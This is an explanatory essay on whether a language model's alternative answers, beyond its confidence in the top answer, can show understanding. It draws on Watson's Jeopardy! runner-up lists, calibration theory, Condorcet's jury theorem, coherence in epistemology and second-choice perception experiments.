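# Alternative answers as a test of a language model's understanding

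## What a model's alternative answers are and what they might show

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation. Its alternative answers are the ones it could have given instead, either lower-ranked answers or those it would return if asked again. These may be a clue to how much the model understands. If its first answer is right but its second is absurd, the first may owe more to word association than to comprehension. The more usual evidence is the model's confidence in its top answer, and it is unclear whether the alternatives distinguish shallow from genuine comprehension any better. That depends a good deal on what one means by "alternatives", "confidence" and "understanding".

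### Watson's second and third choices

The idea appeared in public as early as February 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants see a clue under a category heading and reply with what it describes. The broadcast also showed Watson's top three answers, with a confidence figure beside each, and Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, welcomed the display for the insight it gave into the range of possible answers. According to Briefly's *Jeopardy!'s Most Infamous Moment Haunted the Show's Fans*, David Ferrucci, who led the project, wanted the list to demonstrate that Watson was reasoning and not merely producing answers.

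It had the opposite effect on some viewers. A critic in The New Atlantis (2011) listed odd examples. In the category "Name the Decade", one clue mentioned Klaus Barbie's life sentence and the first criminal conviction by DNA. The correct response was the 1980s, but none of Watson's top three answers was a decade. Another clue asked for a literary character whose victims include Severus Snape, and Watson gave Harry Potter 37% confidence and the correct answer, Voldemort, 20%. On a third clue, Watson's top answer, "Steve Wynn", was correct, but its second answer was the same man, listed as "Stephen A. Wynn". A member of a computing mailing list remembered a clue about the holder of a Cambridge professorship in the 1600s, for which Watson chose Newton and ranked Stephen Hawking second. Lux (2011), in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, agreed that the lower choices were "sometimes totally unreasonable".

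The New Atlantis critic concluded that Watson could not process natural language in any sophisticated way, because a system that could would not make such category errors. He added that any moderately educated person could sort Watson's candidate answers at a glance into those that make no sense, those that sound right and those that might be right, and that Watson came nowhere near doing this. The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* calls the worst answers "howlers", meaning answers that people can see are wrong even if they do not know the right one. The famous howler of the match was "Toronto", given under the category "U.S. Cities".

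Watson's defenders had two replies. One was that Watson did not treat a category as a strict rule about the type of answer to give. CIO Insight's *IBM's Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* (2011) reports that Ferrucci explained after the Toronto answer that category names on the show "only weakly suggest" the answer, so Watson gave them little weight. The words "U.S. city" would have counted for more if they had been in the clue itself. Similarly, the word "decade" appeared only in the heading of the decade clue.

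Experiments supported this design. Welty, Murdock and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*, tested versions of Watson on 3,500 past clues. Watson answered 65.5% correctly with no type checking, but only 55.3% when it discarded every candidate that a type checker judged to be of the wrong type. The checker made mistakes, and Watson could not recover a right answer once it had been discarded. When Watson instead used the same checker's verdict as one score among many, it answered 67.9% correctly, and with the full set of type checkers it reached 70.4%. Keeping candidates that seemed to be of the wrong type therefore improved Watson's first answers, but it also let some silly runners-up appear on screen.

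The second reply was that a displayed list reflects the procedure that made it. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a pipeline that searched stored documents for several hundred candidates, kept roughly a hundred of them after a lightweight filter, scored those with more than fifty separate components, merged duplicates and ranked the results. The merging step should have joined the two Wynns, but it relied on name patterns and lookup tables, and *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) calls the detection of equivalent answers noisy. The percentages look strange because, according to the same paper, Watson computed a confidence for each candidate separately, so they did not have to add up to 100. For a clue about listening in on private conversations, it gave "eavesdropper" 79% and "eavesdropping" 49%.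 Lux wondered whether the odd alternatives were a flaw in the display, perhaps a late addition for entertainment. The display was not a late addition, since Isegoria's *What is IBM's Watson Supercomputer?* (2010) describes a monitor that already showed Watson's top five answers to audiences the year before.

These replies explain the decade clue and the Wynns well, but Harry Potter less well. He is a literary character, so he was the right type of answer, and Watson made no merging error. The names in the clue probably appear alongside his more than anyone else's, and Watson's scoring probably gave too little weight to the difference between a hero and a murderer. Yet the right answer was second on the list, as Chicago was behind Toronto. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* notes that when a clue asked for a period of art and Watson said "Picasso", the correct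 period was lower on the list with a small probability. The New Atlantis critic thought a human player with access to Watson's list might be unbeatable. So the lists are evidence against Watson's judgement, but also evidence that it had information its top answers left out.

### How a language model produces alternatives

Watson found its candidate answers by search. A current language model assigns a probability to every continuation rather than keeping a list of candidates, and the several ways people get alternative answers from it don't all give the same result.

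The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. In this made-up example, the first token is "The" with probability 0.40, "Canberra" with 0.35, "Sydney" with 0.20 and something else with 0.05. If the model starts with a city name, it stops there. If it starts with "The", it continues with "capital is" (0.6) or "answer is" (0.4), and then names Canberra (0.7) or Sydney (0.3). Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of each complete answer.

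| Complete answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.350 |
| Sydney | 0.200 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.168 |
| The answer is Canberra | 0.112 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.072 |
| The answer is Sydney | 0.048 |
| Anything else | 0.050 |

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step and returns only one answer. Here it starts with "The" and produces "The capital is Canberra", which is less than half as probable as "Canberra".

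Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so asking the same question again can give a different reply. In ten samples from this model, we would expect about six to name Canberra and three to name Sydney, in various wordings. It matters that we add up the probabilities of wordings that give the same answer, because Canberra's total is 0.63 but no single string has more than 0.35. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over distinct meanings, uses this kind of grouping.

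A setting called temperature (T) controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the chance that the model above opens with "Sydney" falls from 0.20 to about 0.12, and at T = 2 it rises to about 0.24 (treating the leftover 0.05 as one token). As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so how much a model's answers vary depends on the temperature as well as the model.

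Beam search tries to find the most probable whole answers. It extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the best few at each step. The answers left at the end are called beam candidates, and some researchers compute uncertainty scores from them. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and the search keeps two partial answers at each step. After the first step it keeps "The" and "Canberra" and drops "Sydney", so it finishes with "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". These two candidates mean the same thing, and "Sydney" was more probable than the one in second place. If the search keeps three partial answers instead, "Sydney" remains among the candidates.

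Multiple-choice questions allow a shortcut. A researcher labels the options with letters, reads the probability that the model gives to each letter, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting option probabilities are exact and take little compute. But the person who wrote the question chose the options. If one of the distractors (the wrong options) is Toronto, the model has to give it some probability, even if it would never have offered Toronto unprompted.

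Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often nearly determines the answer, so the probability of the final token can be close to 1. Alternative answers then come from other lines of reasoning the model might have written, and finding them requires sampling the whole response again.

### Confidence in the top answer

Confidence in the top answer can also be measured in three ways. The simplest is the probability of the answer, computed as above. This depends on wording as well as content, and long answers score low because their probability is a product of many numbers smaller than 1. Researchers often average over the tokens to offset the effect of length. The second measure is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown the question with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. The third is the percentage the model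 writes when asked how sure it is.

The three need not match. For the answer "Canberra", the invented model above might have a string probability of 0.35, a verdict of 0.9 and a stated confidence of 95%. The first figure is low partly because other wordings of the same reply have a combined probability of 0.28; including them would raise it to 0.63. Anyone comparing alternatives with "confidence" therefore has to specify which measure they used, because a poor choice can make the alternatives look better than they are.

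A commenter on Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* (2011) suggested that a large gap between the scores of Watson's first and second choices was a sign that the first was right. The gap takes into account the score of an alternative answer, but not whether that answer was sensible.

### Agreement, plausibility and consistency

Alternative answers have several properties that are easy to confuse. One is agreement, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A model that answers "Canberra" in all ten samples has higher agreement than one that does so in six. Agreement is simple to measure, and most research measures it, but it doesn't reflect what the other answers are.

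Plausibility is how sensible an alternative is as a reply to the question, whether or not it is correct. Suppose two models each answer "Canberra" in six of ten samples. In the other four, one gives "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and the other gives "Toronto" and "kangaroo". Most people would judge the second model to have the weaker grasp of the question, even though both give the top answer equally often. Plausibility comes in degrees. Hawking, as an alternative to Watson's answer of Newton, did hold the professorship in the clue, but he is far from the right century. A sensible alternative can also have a shallow source. "Sydney" appears near "Australia" in a great deal of text, so word association alone could make it the second most common answer.

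Cross-question consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to different questions fit together. If a model says that Australia's capital is Canberra but that its federal parliament meets in Sydney, those answers don't fit together, even if the model gives the same answer every time it is asked each question. Answers that fit together can still be false, as when a model places the capital, the parliament and the High Court all in Sydney.

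People also hope to infer different things from these properties. The most modest aim is to tell whether a particular answer is correct. A somewhat larger aim is to tell whether the model knows the fact. These differ because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model that usually gets a fact right can miss it in one sample. The largest aim is to tell whether the model understands the subject.

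Two of Watson's responses show how much the credit for an answer can differ from the understanding behind it. In the category "Beatles People", a clue quoted the lyric about a silver hammer coming down on someone's head, and Watson replied "Maxwell's silver hammer". The host accepted this, although the answer was clearly meant to be a person and Watson seems to have matched the lyric. Another clue asked for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg. Watson said "leg" and lost money. As Lieberman observed, a leg is a body part and not an oddity, but Watson had found that legs were involved. It had most of the fact but could not turn it into an answer.

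Understanding here means applying a fact or concept correctly across the questions it bears on, rather than getting one question right by association. A model that understands what a capital city is should be able to say where the parliament sits and where most foreign ambassadors live, and should not name a person when asked for a city. A model can understand something partially, and can understand one subject but not another. Giving consistent and correct answers across questions comes closest to understanding in this sense, while agreement on a single question is furthest from it.

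Some philosophers would object that no pattern of outputs could establish understanding. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that two systems could behave identically on every actual and possible input and still differ in whether they are intelligent, because the processing behind the behaviour differs. His example is a machine that only looks up stored sensible replies to every possible conversation, which he says "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in Grant 2022). The argument applies to alternative answers too, since they are also behaviour. In reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour does reveal its lack of intelligence, and *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) denies that a memorising machine could pass a proper conversational test. The definition above does not depend on settling this dispute,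 because it names an ability, and outputs can be evidence of an ability whether or not understanding in some fuller sense requires more.

### Judging a score: AUROC and calibration

Researchers compare a model's alternative answers with its confidence by turning each into a number, such as the share of samples that agree or the probability of the top answer, and checking how well each number tracks correctness. They mostly use two measures for this check, and the same number can do well on one and badly on the other.

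AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a model gets three questions right, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. These make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. It would be 1 if every correct answer scored above every incorrect one, and random scores would average 0.5.

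Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, it is well calibrated at that level when about eighty of them are right. A single answer is weak evidence about calibration. For example, the Associated Press (2011) reported that Watson correctly guessed Baghdad at 32% confidence, but a well-calibrated system should get about a third of its guesses right at that confidence.

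AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.83 but ruins any calibration they had. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because its scores are all the same. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of good ordering with two imaginary systems that both get 40% of questions right. One has perfect confidence estimates, and if it answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, it gets 80% of those right. The other has no useful confidence estimates and stays at 40% however selective it is. On *Jeopardy!*, where a wrong answer costs money, that difference could decide a game.

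Both measures start from a list of answers marked right or wrong. Watson's "Maxwell's silver hammer" would be marked right and "leg" wrong, and a score that predicted both marks would get full credit. A high AUROC is therefore direct evidence that a score can pick out correct answers, but only indirect evidence about whether the model knows the fact or understands the subject.

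## What theory allows alternative answers to reveal

Suppose the probability a model gives its top answer is perfectly calibrated. Among all questions where that probability is 0.6, the top answer is right 60% of the time, and someone who knows only the probability can do no better than predict 60% for each question. Alternative answers can improve on that prediction only if they help separate the questions into groups where the top answer is right more than 60% of the time and groups where it is right less often.

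### How alternatives can sort questions

Calibration leaves room for sorting because it constrains only averages. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom do have cancer. The classifier is calibrated for that group. Yet the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The name for what the classifier loses by lumping them together is grouping loss. If Q is the true probability in each case and C is the average of Q over all cases with the same score, then, measured by squared error,

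grouping loss = average of (Q − C)²

With two equal subgroups at 1.0 and 0.2, C is 0.6 and the loss is 0.16. A calibration check cannot detect this loss because the errors in the two subgroups cancel.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated grouping loss by dividing cases with the same score into regions and comparing success rates between regions. This gives a lower bound because the comparison misses differences within a region. They found grouping loss in trained vision and language models, notably on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same method to the confidence scores of large language models. There is therefore good reason to think that questions with equal confidence often differ in difficulty. These results don't establish whether alternative answers can distinguish such questions, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues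 formed their regions from input features.

Alternative answers could help predict whether the top answer is right even when the top answer's confidence does not. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions. On 50 of them, a single alternative has the remaining 0.4, and on the other 50, ten alternatives have 0.04 each. If the top answer is right on 40% of the first group and 80% of the second, overall accuracy is still 60%. Top-answer confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions, but a score based on the number of alternatives has an AUROC of 0.71. The first group could just as easily be the more accurate one. A single strong alternative may indicate a common confusion, such as Sydney for Canberra, or it may mean that the model has ruled out all but two good candidates. Only data can show which is more common.

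A stricter kind of calibration would rule this out. A model is jointly calibrated if, among all questions with the same full list of probabilities, each answer is right as often as its own probability indicates. On the questions above, the top answer would then be right 60% of the time in both batches. How the remaining probability is divided would add no information about whether the top answer is right, and it could mislead. Suppose one question has two answers with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and another has a top answer with 0.6 and ten other answers with 0.04 each. The entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.99 bits for the first question and 2.30 bits for the second. A score based on entropy would therefore rate the first question's top answer as safer, although it is right less often.

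However, joint calibration concerns the sizes of the probabilities, and for open questions these don't show what the answers are. The probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 could belong to Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne or to Canberra, Toronto and "kangaroo". If top answers turn out to be wrong more often when the alternatives are silly than when they are sensible, the plausibility of the alternatives would separate questions that no formula based on the probabilities alone could. Agreement lacks this advantage because it depends on how the probability is distributed.

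In practice most models are not perfectly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, trained only to continue text, are remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when confidence is measured by repeated sampling. Training a model to follow instructions by reinforcement learning systematically breaks this calibration, and so does having it write out its reasoning before answering. Most people use models that have been trained this way and that often write out their reasoning first.

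Alternative answers help when a model's overconfidence varies from question to question. For example, a model might state 90% confidence in its answers to two questions but, when sampled ten times on each, repeat one answer all ten times and the other only five. That difference may show which confidence score is less trustworthy. If every score of 0.9 instead corresponds to a 70% chance of being right, a researcher can relabel the scores without using alternatives.

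Alternative strings can also add information because some may be other wordings of the top answer. Suppose the top string has probability 0.35 on each of two questions. On one, much of the remaining probability goes to other wordings of the same answer, as in the Canberra example, while on the other it all goes to different answers. The top string's probability doesn't distinguish the two questions, but grouping samples by meaning does. This improves the measure of confidence in the top answer, but it has little to do with whether the other answers make sense.

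Alternative answers can show partial knowledge even where they cannot help predict whether the top answer is correct. Suppose a jointly calibrated model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 on one four-option question, and 0.5, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 on another. The top answer is right half the time on both. When it is wrong, the second choice is right 80% of the time on the first question but only about a third of the time on the second, so on the first the model had nearly ruled out two options. If knowledge were all-or-none, with every answer either known or guessed blindly, such cases would not occur. Checking only the top answer's confidence would miss this partial knowledge because, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, that check does not test whether the smaller probabilities are calibrated.

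Alternative answers can also show how bad an error would be. Suppose a model gives a drug dose as 10 mg with probability 0.6, and its probabilities are calibrated. If the remaining probability is split equally between 9 mg and 11 mg, the answer is off by 0.4 mg on average. If it is all on 100 mg, the answer is off by 36 mg on average. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so a doctor would want to see the alternatives to judge how large an error might be.

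### What a majority of samples estimates

Asking a model the same question many times gives a better and better estimate of what it tends to answer. That is not always the truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability p. For an odd number of samples n, the chance that the majority is correct is

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

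where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples. The second column of the table gives the results for p = 0.4.

| Samples | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.8 on three quarters of questions, 0.4 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| 11 | 25% | 99% | 80% |
| 101 | 2% | nearly 100% | 76% |

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem uses the same formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, if jurors judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. If jurors are more often wrong than right, the majority approaches certain error. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists a further condition, that there are exactly two alternatives. With more than two, the correct answer only has to be the model's most common one, even if its probability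 is below one half. For example, an answer with probability 0.4 will win a long vote against two rivals at 0.3 each.

The failure at p = 0.4 occurs because each sample is more likely to be wrong than right, not because the samples lack independence. Once the model, the question and the settings are fixed, the samples are independent, since each draw uses fresh randomness, like another toss of the same biased coin. Across many questions, however, the samples are strongly correlated, because a model that misses a question once is likely to miss it again.

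This model is right in 70% of single samples. If all its samples were independent across questions, the theorem would predict that a majority of 101 would almost never be wrong. Instead, the last column shows accuracy rising to 80% with 11 samples and then falling to about 76%, approaching 75%. Voting at first corrects slips on the easier questions, but afterwards it mostly makes errors on the harder ones more certain. One version of the jury theorem allows for misleading circumstances, but it doesn't guarantee steady improvement here because this model doesn't meet its condition. Questions that the model has a 60% chance of getting right would have to be at least as common as questions with a 40% chance, and likewise for every other pair of chances that add up to 100%.

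*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains the ceiling with the example of a jury. Jurors all observe the same testimony and exhibits rather than the crime itself, so if that evidence points to the wrong person, adding jurors does not help. As jurors are added, the chance of a correct majority therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For samples from a language model, the model's weights and the wording of the question take the place of the shared evidence.

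The correlation also limits how much a larger sample helps. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the effective number of independent voters as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters give a vote share about as precise as ten independent voters would. In the mixed example the correlation is about 0.14, so no number of samples can give a more precise vote share than about seven independent ones.

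A large majority can be strong evidence for or against an answer, depending on the chance p that each vote is right. If d is the difference between the votes for the two answers, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). With p = 0.7 and 14 votes, a majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the count is 8 to 6, and 99.9% when it is 11 to 3. If p is 0.4, the same 11-to-3 majority is right only about 4% of the time. Someone reading the votes doesn't know p for the question at hand, so they can't tell from the margin which case applies.

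The minority answers may still be useful. At p = 0.4, the majority is correct only 25% of the time, but at least one of 11 samples is correct 99.6% of the time. A person or program that could recognise the right answer some other way could pick it out, much as a human player might have used Watson's list.

### When agreeing witnesses make a claim more probable

Philosophers have studied a similar problem for decades, because the reliability of memory, the senses and other people's testimony seems to depend partly on how well their reports fit together. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report may add little, but if the witnesses could have told very many different false stories, choosing the same one would be a remarkable coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic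 Justification* quotes a passage in which Lewis compares this to drawing the only white marble from a large number several times in a row.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, including John. Each witness has a 20% chance of having recognised the culprit and otherwise names one of the 100 at random. A witness names John with probability 20.8% if John is guilty and 0.8% if he is innocent, so each report naming him multiplies the odds of his guilt by 26. One such report raises the probability that he is guilty from 1% to 21%, a second to 87% and a third to 99.4%.

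The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent given the facts, meaning that once we know whether John is guilty, one report doesn't change the probability of the next. If the second witness copies the first, the probability stays at 21%. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, quotes Lewis's remark that otherwise unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement".

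Each witness must also have some credibility alone. In 1985 Laurence BonJour, who then held that beliefs could be justified purely by how well they fit together, argued that agreement among independent witnesses would be enough even if none of them had any credibility alone. Olsson proved that this is wrong if independence has its usual meaning in probability theory. If no report by itself changes the probability of its own claim, the reports together don't change the probability of the combined claims either. In the example, if three witnesses guessing at random all named John, he would still be only 1% likely to be guilty.

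Lewis's argument also depends on false stories being varied. Suppose that the witnesses who did not recognise the culprit all name John because he has a criminal record. Each witness then names John with probability 1 if he is guilty and 0.8 if he is innocent, so each report multiplies the odds of his guilt by only 1.25. Three such reports raise the probability from 1% to just under 2%. The witnesses are still independent given the facts, and each has a little credibility, but their errors coincide. Answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital is an error of this kind.

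### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Witnesses may also make different claims that support one another, for example that a suspect was at the scene, owned the right kind of gun and deposited a large sum in a bank account the next day. Philosophers call such a set of claims coherent, and this coherence is close to cross-question consistency. Two results from the early 2000s show that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally credible.

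*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) compares two sets of three claims. Before any reports, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how many claims are likely to be false. Reliability in the table is 1 − q/p, where q is the chance that a source reports a claim if it is false and p is the chance if it is true. A reliability of 0.9 therefore means that a source is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false.

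| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all are true after reports, reliability 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Chance that all are true after reports, reliability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

When the sources are very reliable, the main danger is that one of them made a mistake, which is more likely for set A. When they are less reliable, two mistakes become a serious possibility, and set B is less likely to be true. If a measure ranks A as more coherent, the more coherent set is therefore less likely to be true at a reliability of 0.9. If it ranks B as more coherent, the same is true at 0.5. The example applies to any measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and ranks every pair of sets.

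Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in his 2005 book *Against Coherence*. He considered two witnesses who make the same claim and whose reliability is uncertain. He showed that, for any measure of coherence that does not give all such cases the same score, the probability that the witnesses are reliable can be chosen so that greater coherence goes with a lower chance of truth. Both results apply to comparisons between different sets of claims or different background probabilities. They do not overturn the calculation about John, in which the claim stays the same and another independent, credible witness always makes it more probable.

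Defenders of coherence have questioned what the proofs assume. In *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book, Huemer (2006) argues that coherence depends partly on where reports come from. A witness who repeats an improbable story several times doesn't make it much more coherent, but it is impressive when several people tell the same story separately. A measure based only on the content of the reports can't distinguish these cases. Huemer also objects to Olsson's choice of what to hold fixed. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If those separate probabilities stay the same, the set that is more coherent on this measure is always more likely to be true. The danger of this reply is that, with enough held fixed, the connection between coherence and likely truth becomes true by definition.

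Others accept the results but think coherence is still useful. Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, construct a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of sets unranked to keep the link between coherence and confidence. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, assesses coherence as a rule of thumb. His simulations suggest that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually comes with higher probability. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, argue that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is lacking. These replies seem reasonable for ordinary life, where most sources are somewhat independent, but they help less with a single language model.

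### Samples as witnesses

One sample from a model usually has some credibility. If the model answers most questions in a subject correctly, its answer makes a claim more probable, though on questions where a mistake is common in written text, the answer may leave that probability unchanged or lower it. Independence is the greater problem, because repeated samples can be closer to Huemer's witness repeating a story than to Lewis's strangers. Suppose that a model gives its most common answer to each question in 90% of samples. That answer is right on 70% of questions, and the other answers are scattered and never right. A single sample is then correct 63% of the time. Ten identical samples make it practically certain that the answer is the model's most common one, which raises the figure to 70%, but a thousand more identical samples would not raise it further.

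Changing what the model receives can make its errors less alike. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings, using the same underlying model with different examples and context. Their verdicts agreed far more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But 24% to 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. Voting can therefore help even when errors aren't fully independent, provided enough of them differ. Separate models are another option, but they may share errors too. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models across four tasks, notes that their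 errors often fall on the same cases.

A common source for the answers is less of a drawback when they are used to test understanding. Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel is usually untrue, yet may be more coherent than reality. Its plot is evidence that the novelist kept track of the events, though not that they took place. Similarly, answers that fit together across many questions could be evidence that a model has an organised picture of a subject, even though each answer adds little independent support for the others. To count as understanding in the sense used here, the picture must also be largely correct, which coherence alone can't establish.

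Interpreting disagreement requires fewer assumptions than interpreting agreement. If ten samples on a question with one right answer split six to four between two answers, at least four are wrong, whereas ten identical samples might all be right or all be wrong. Likewise, if a model's answers to different questions contradict one another, at least one is false, no matter how reliable the model is or how much its answers share a source.

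## Second choices and confidence in experiments with people

Psychologists were testing people's second answers half a century before Watson's appeared on television. They wanted to know whether detection is all-or-none, meaning that a person either picks up a signal or learns nothing about it. Their method also shows whether a person who first answers wrongly has partial knowledge of the right answer.

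### The second-choice experiment

In a second-choice experiment, a person has several options, exactly one of which contains a signal, and says which one it is. If the answer is wrong, the person chooses again from the rest. On the all-or-none model, which psychologists call the high-threshold model, the person detects the signal with probability δ and then always chooses correctly. Otherwise the person guesses. With three options and no favourites,

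P(first choice right) = δ + (1 − δ)/3

A wrong first choice can only come from a guess, so the person knows nothing about the two remaining options. The second choice is therefore right half the time, whatever the value of δ. Favouring one option doesn't change this average if the options are right equally often, because someone who always prefers A to B gains as much when A is right as they lose when B is right.

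On the graded model, every option leaves an impression of some strength, and the signal tends to make its own option's impression stronger. The person ranks the options by strength. Let P₁ and P₂ be the chances that the right option comes first and second, and W the chance that it outranks one particular wrong option. It does so whenever it comes first and half the time when it comes second, so W = P₁ + P₂/2. Therefore

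P(second choice right, given that the first was wrong) = P₂/(1 − P₁) = 2(W − P₁)/(1 − P₁)

Suppose the strengths follow bell curves of equal width and the signal raises the average by one standard deviation. Then W is 0.76 and P₁ is 0.63, so second choices are right 69% of the time. When the first choice is wrong, one wrong option happened to leave a strong impression, but the right option is still likely to be stronger than the other wrong option.

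Swets, Tanner and Birdsall (1961), in *Decision Processes in Perception*, ran the experiment with faint lights, and their observers' second choices were right more often than chance. Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010), in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, ran it with touch. Five people said which of three one-second intervals had contained a brief vibration on the fingertip. Their first choices were right about 78% of the time. When their first choices were wrong, their second choices were right in 150 of 223 cases, or 67%. With weaker vibrations, first choices were right 49% of the time on average, and second choices 55%.

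Above-chance second choices show that people had information their first choices left out. They can't by themselves be evidence of understanding, because people also make them when judging vibrations on the fingertip, which involve nothing to understand.

Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, got a different result with letters. Four students saw a grid of 16 letters for three to seven thousandths of a second. Fifteen were irrelevant consonants and the other was S, T or U. The students had to say which of these three it was and, if wrong, choose again from the other two. Their second choices were right with frequencies of .53, .53, .54 and .51, none significantly different from the chance level of .50.

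However, all four figures are slightly above chance. The students made roughly 2,350 second choices, and an average near .53 over that many is more than luck would usually produce, so a little information may have survived. But their first choices were right about half the time, and at that accuracy the bell-curve model predicts .61 for second choices. The all-or-none model's prediction is much closer to the students' average.

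Bricker and Chapanis had reported in 1953 that people who saw a word too briefly to read it did better than chance on their second and later choices. Yellott and Curnow saw no conflict, because a person can recognise some letters of a word and miss others. If the options are "stone", "stove" and "bread", someone who makes out only "sto" will guess between the first two, and if that guess is wrong, their second choice will be right. This can happen even if recognition of each letter is all-or-none. In the grid only one letter mattered, so recognising the others did not help.

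Most questions that people ask a language model are more like words than single letters, since a model can get part of the answer and miss the rest. It might associate a question with Australia and with cities but not with the seat of government. We should therefore expect its second choices to beat chance on many questions, even where it misses the part that matters most.

### Second choices from memory

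Memory researchers use a similar test, in which people study a list of words and later pick out a studied word from among new ones. Parks and Yonelinas (2009), in *Evidence for a Memory Threshold in Second-Choice Recognition Memory Responses*, had people choose twice among four alternatives. Second choices about single words fitted the idea that memory evidence varies by degree, while second choices about which words had appeared together were closer to all-or-none. A word can seem vaguely familiar, but if both words in a pair are familiar, people may have to recall seeing them together, and that can fail completely. If so, above-chance second choices may depend more on familiarity than on knowing how things are connected, although knowing the connections is closer to understanding.

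Other researchers doubt that any all-or-none process is needed. *Testing Recognition Memory Models with Forced-choice Testing* (Ma, 2019) describes model comparisons on second choices, including work by Kellen and Klauer in 2011, that favoured models with purely graded evidence over all-or-none and mixed models.

In 2014 Kellen and Klauer devised a stricter test. People studied some words once and others three times, then ranked three or four words by how likely each was to have been on the list. If people either detect a studied word or have no information about it, a studied word that isn't ranked first should be equally likely to come second whether it was studied once or three times. If evidence is graded, the words studied three times should come second more often when they aren't ranked first. The results matched the graded prediction.

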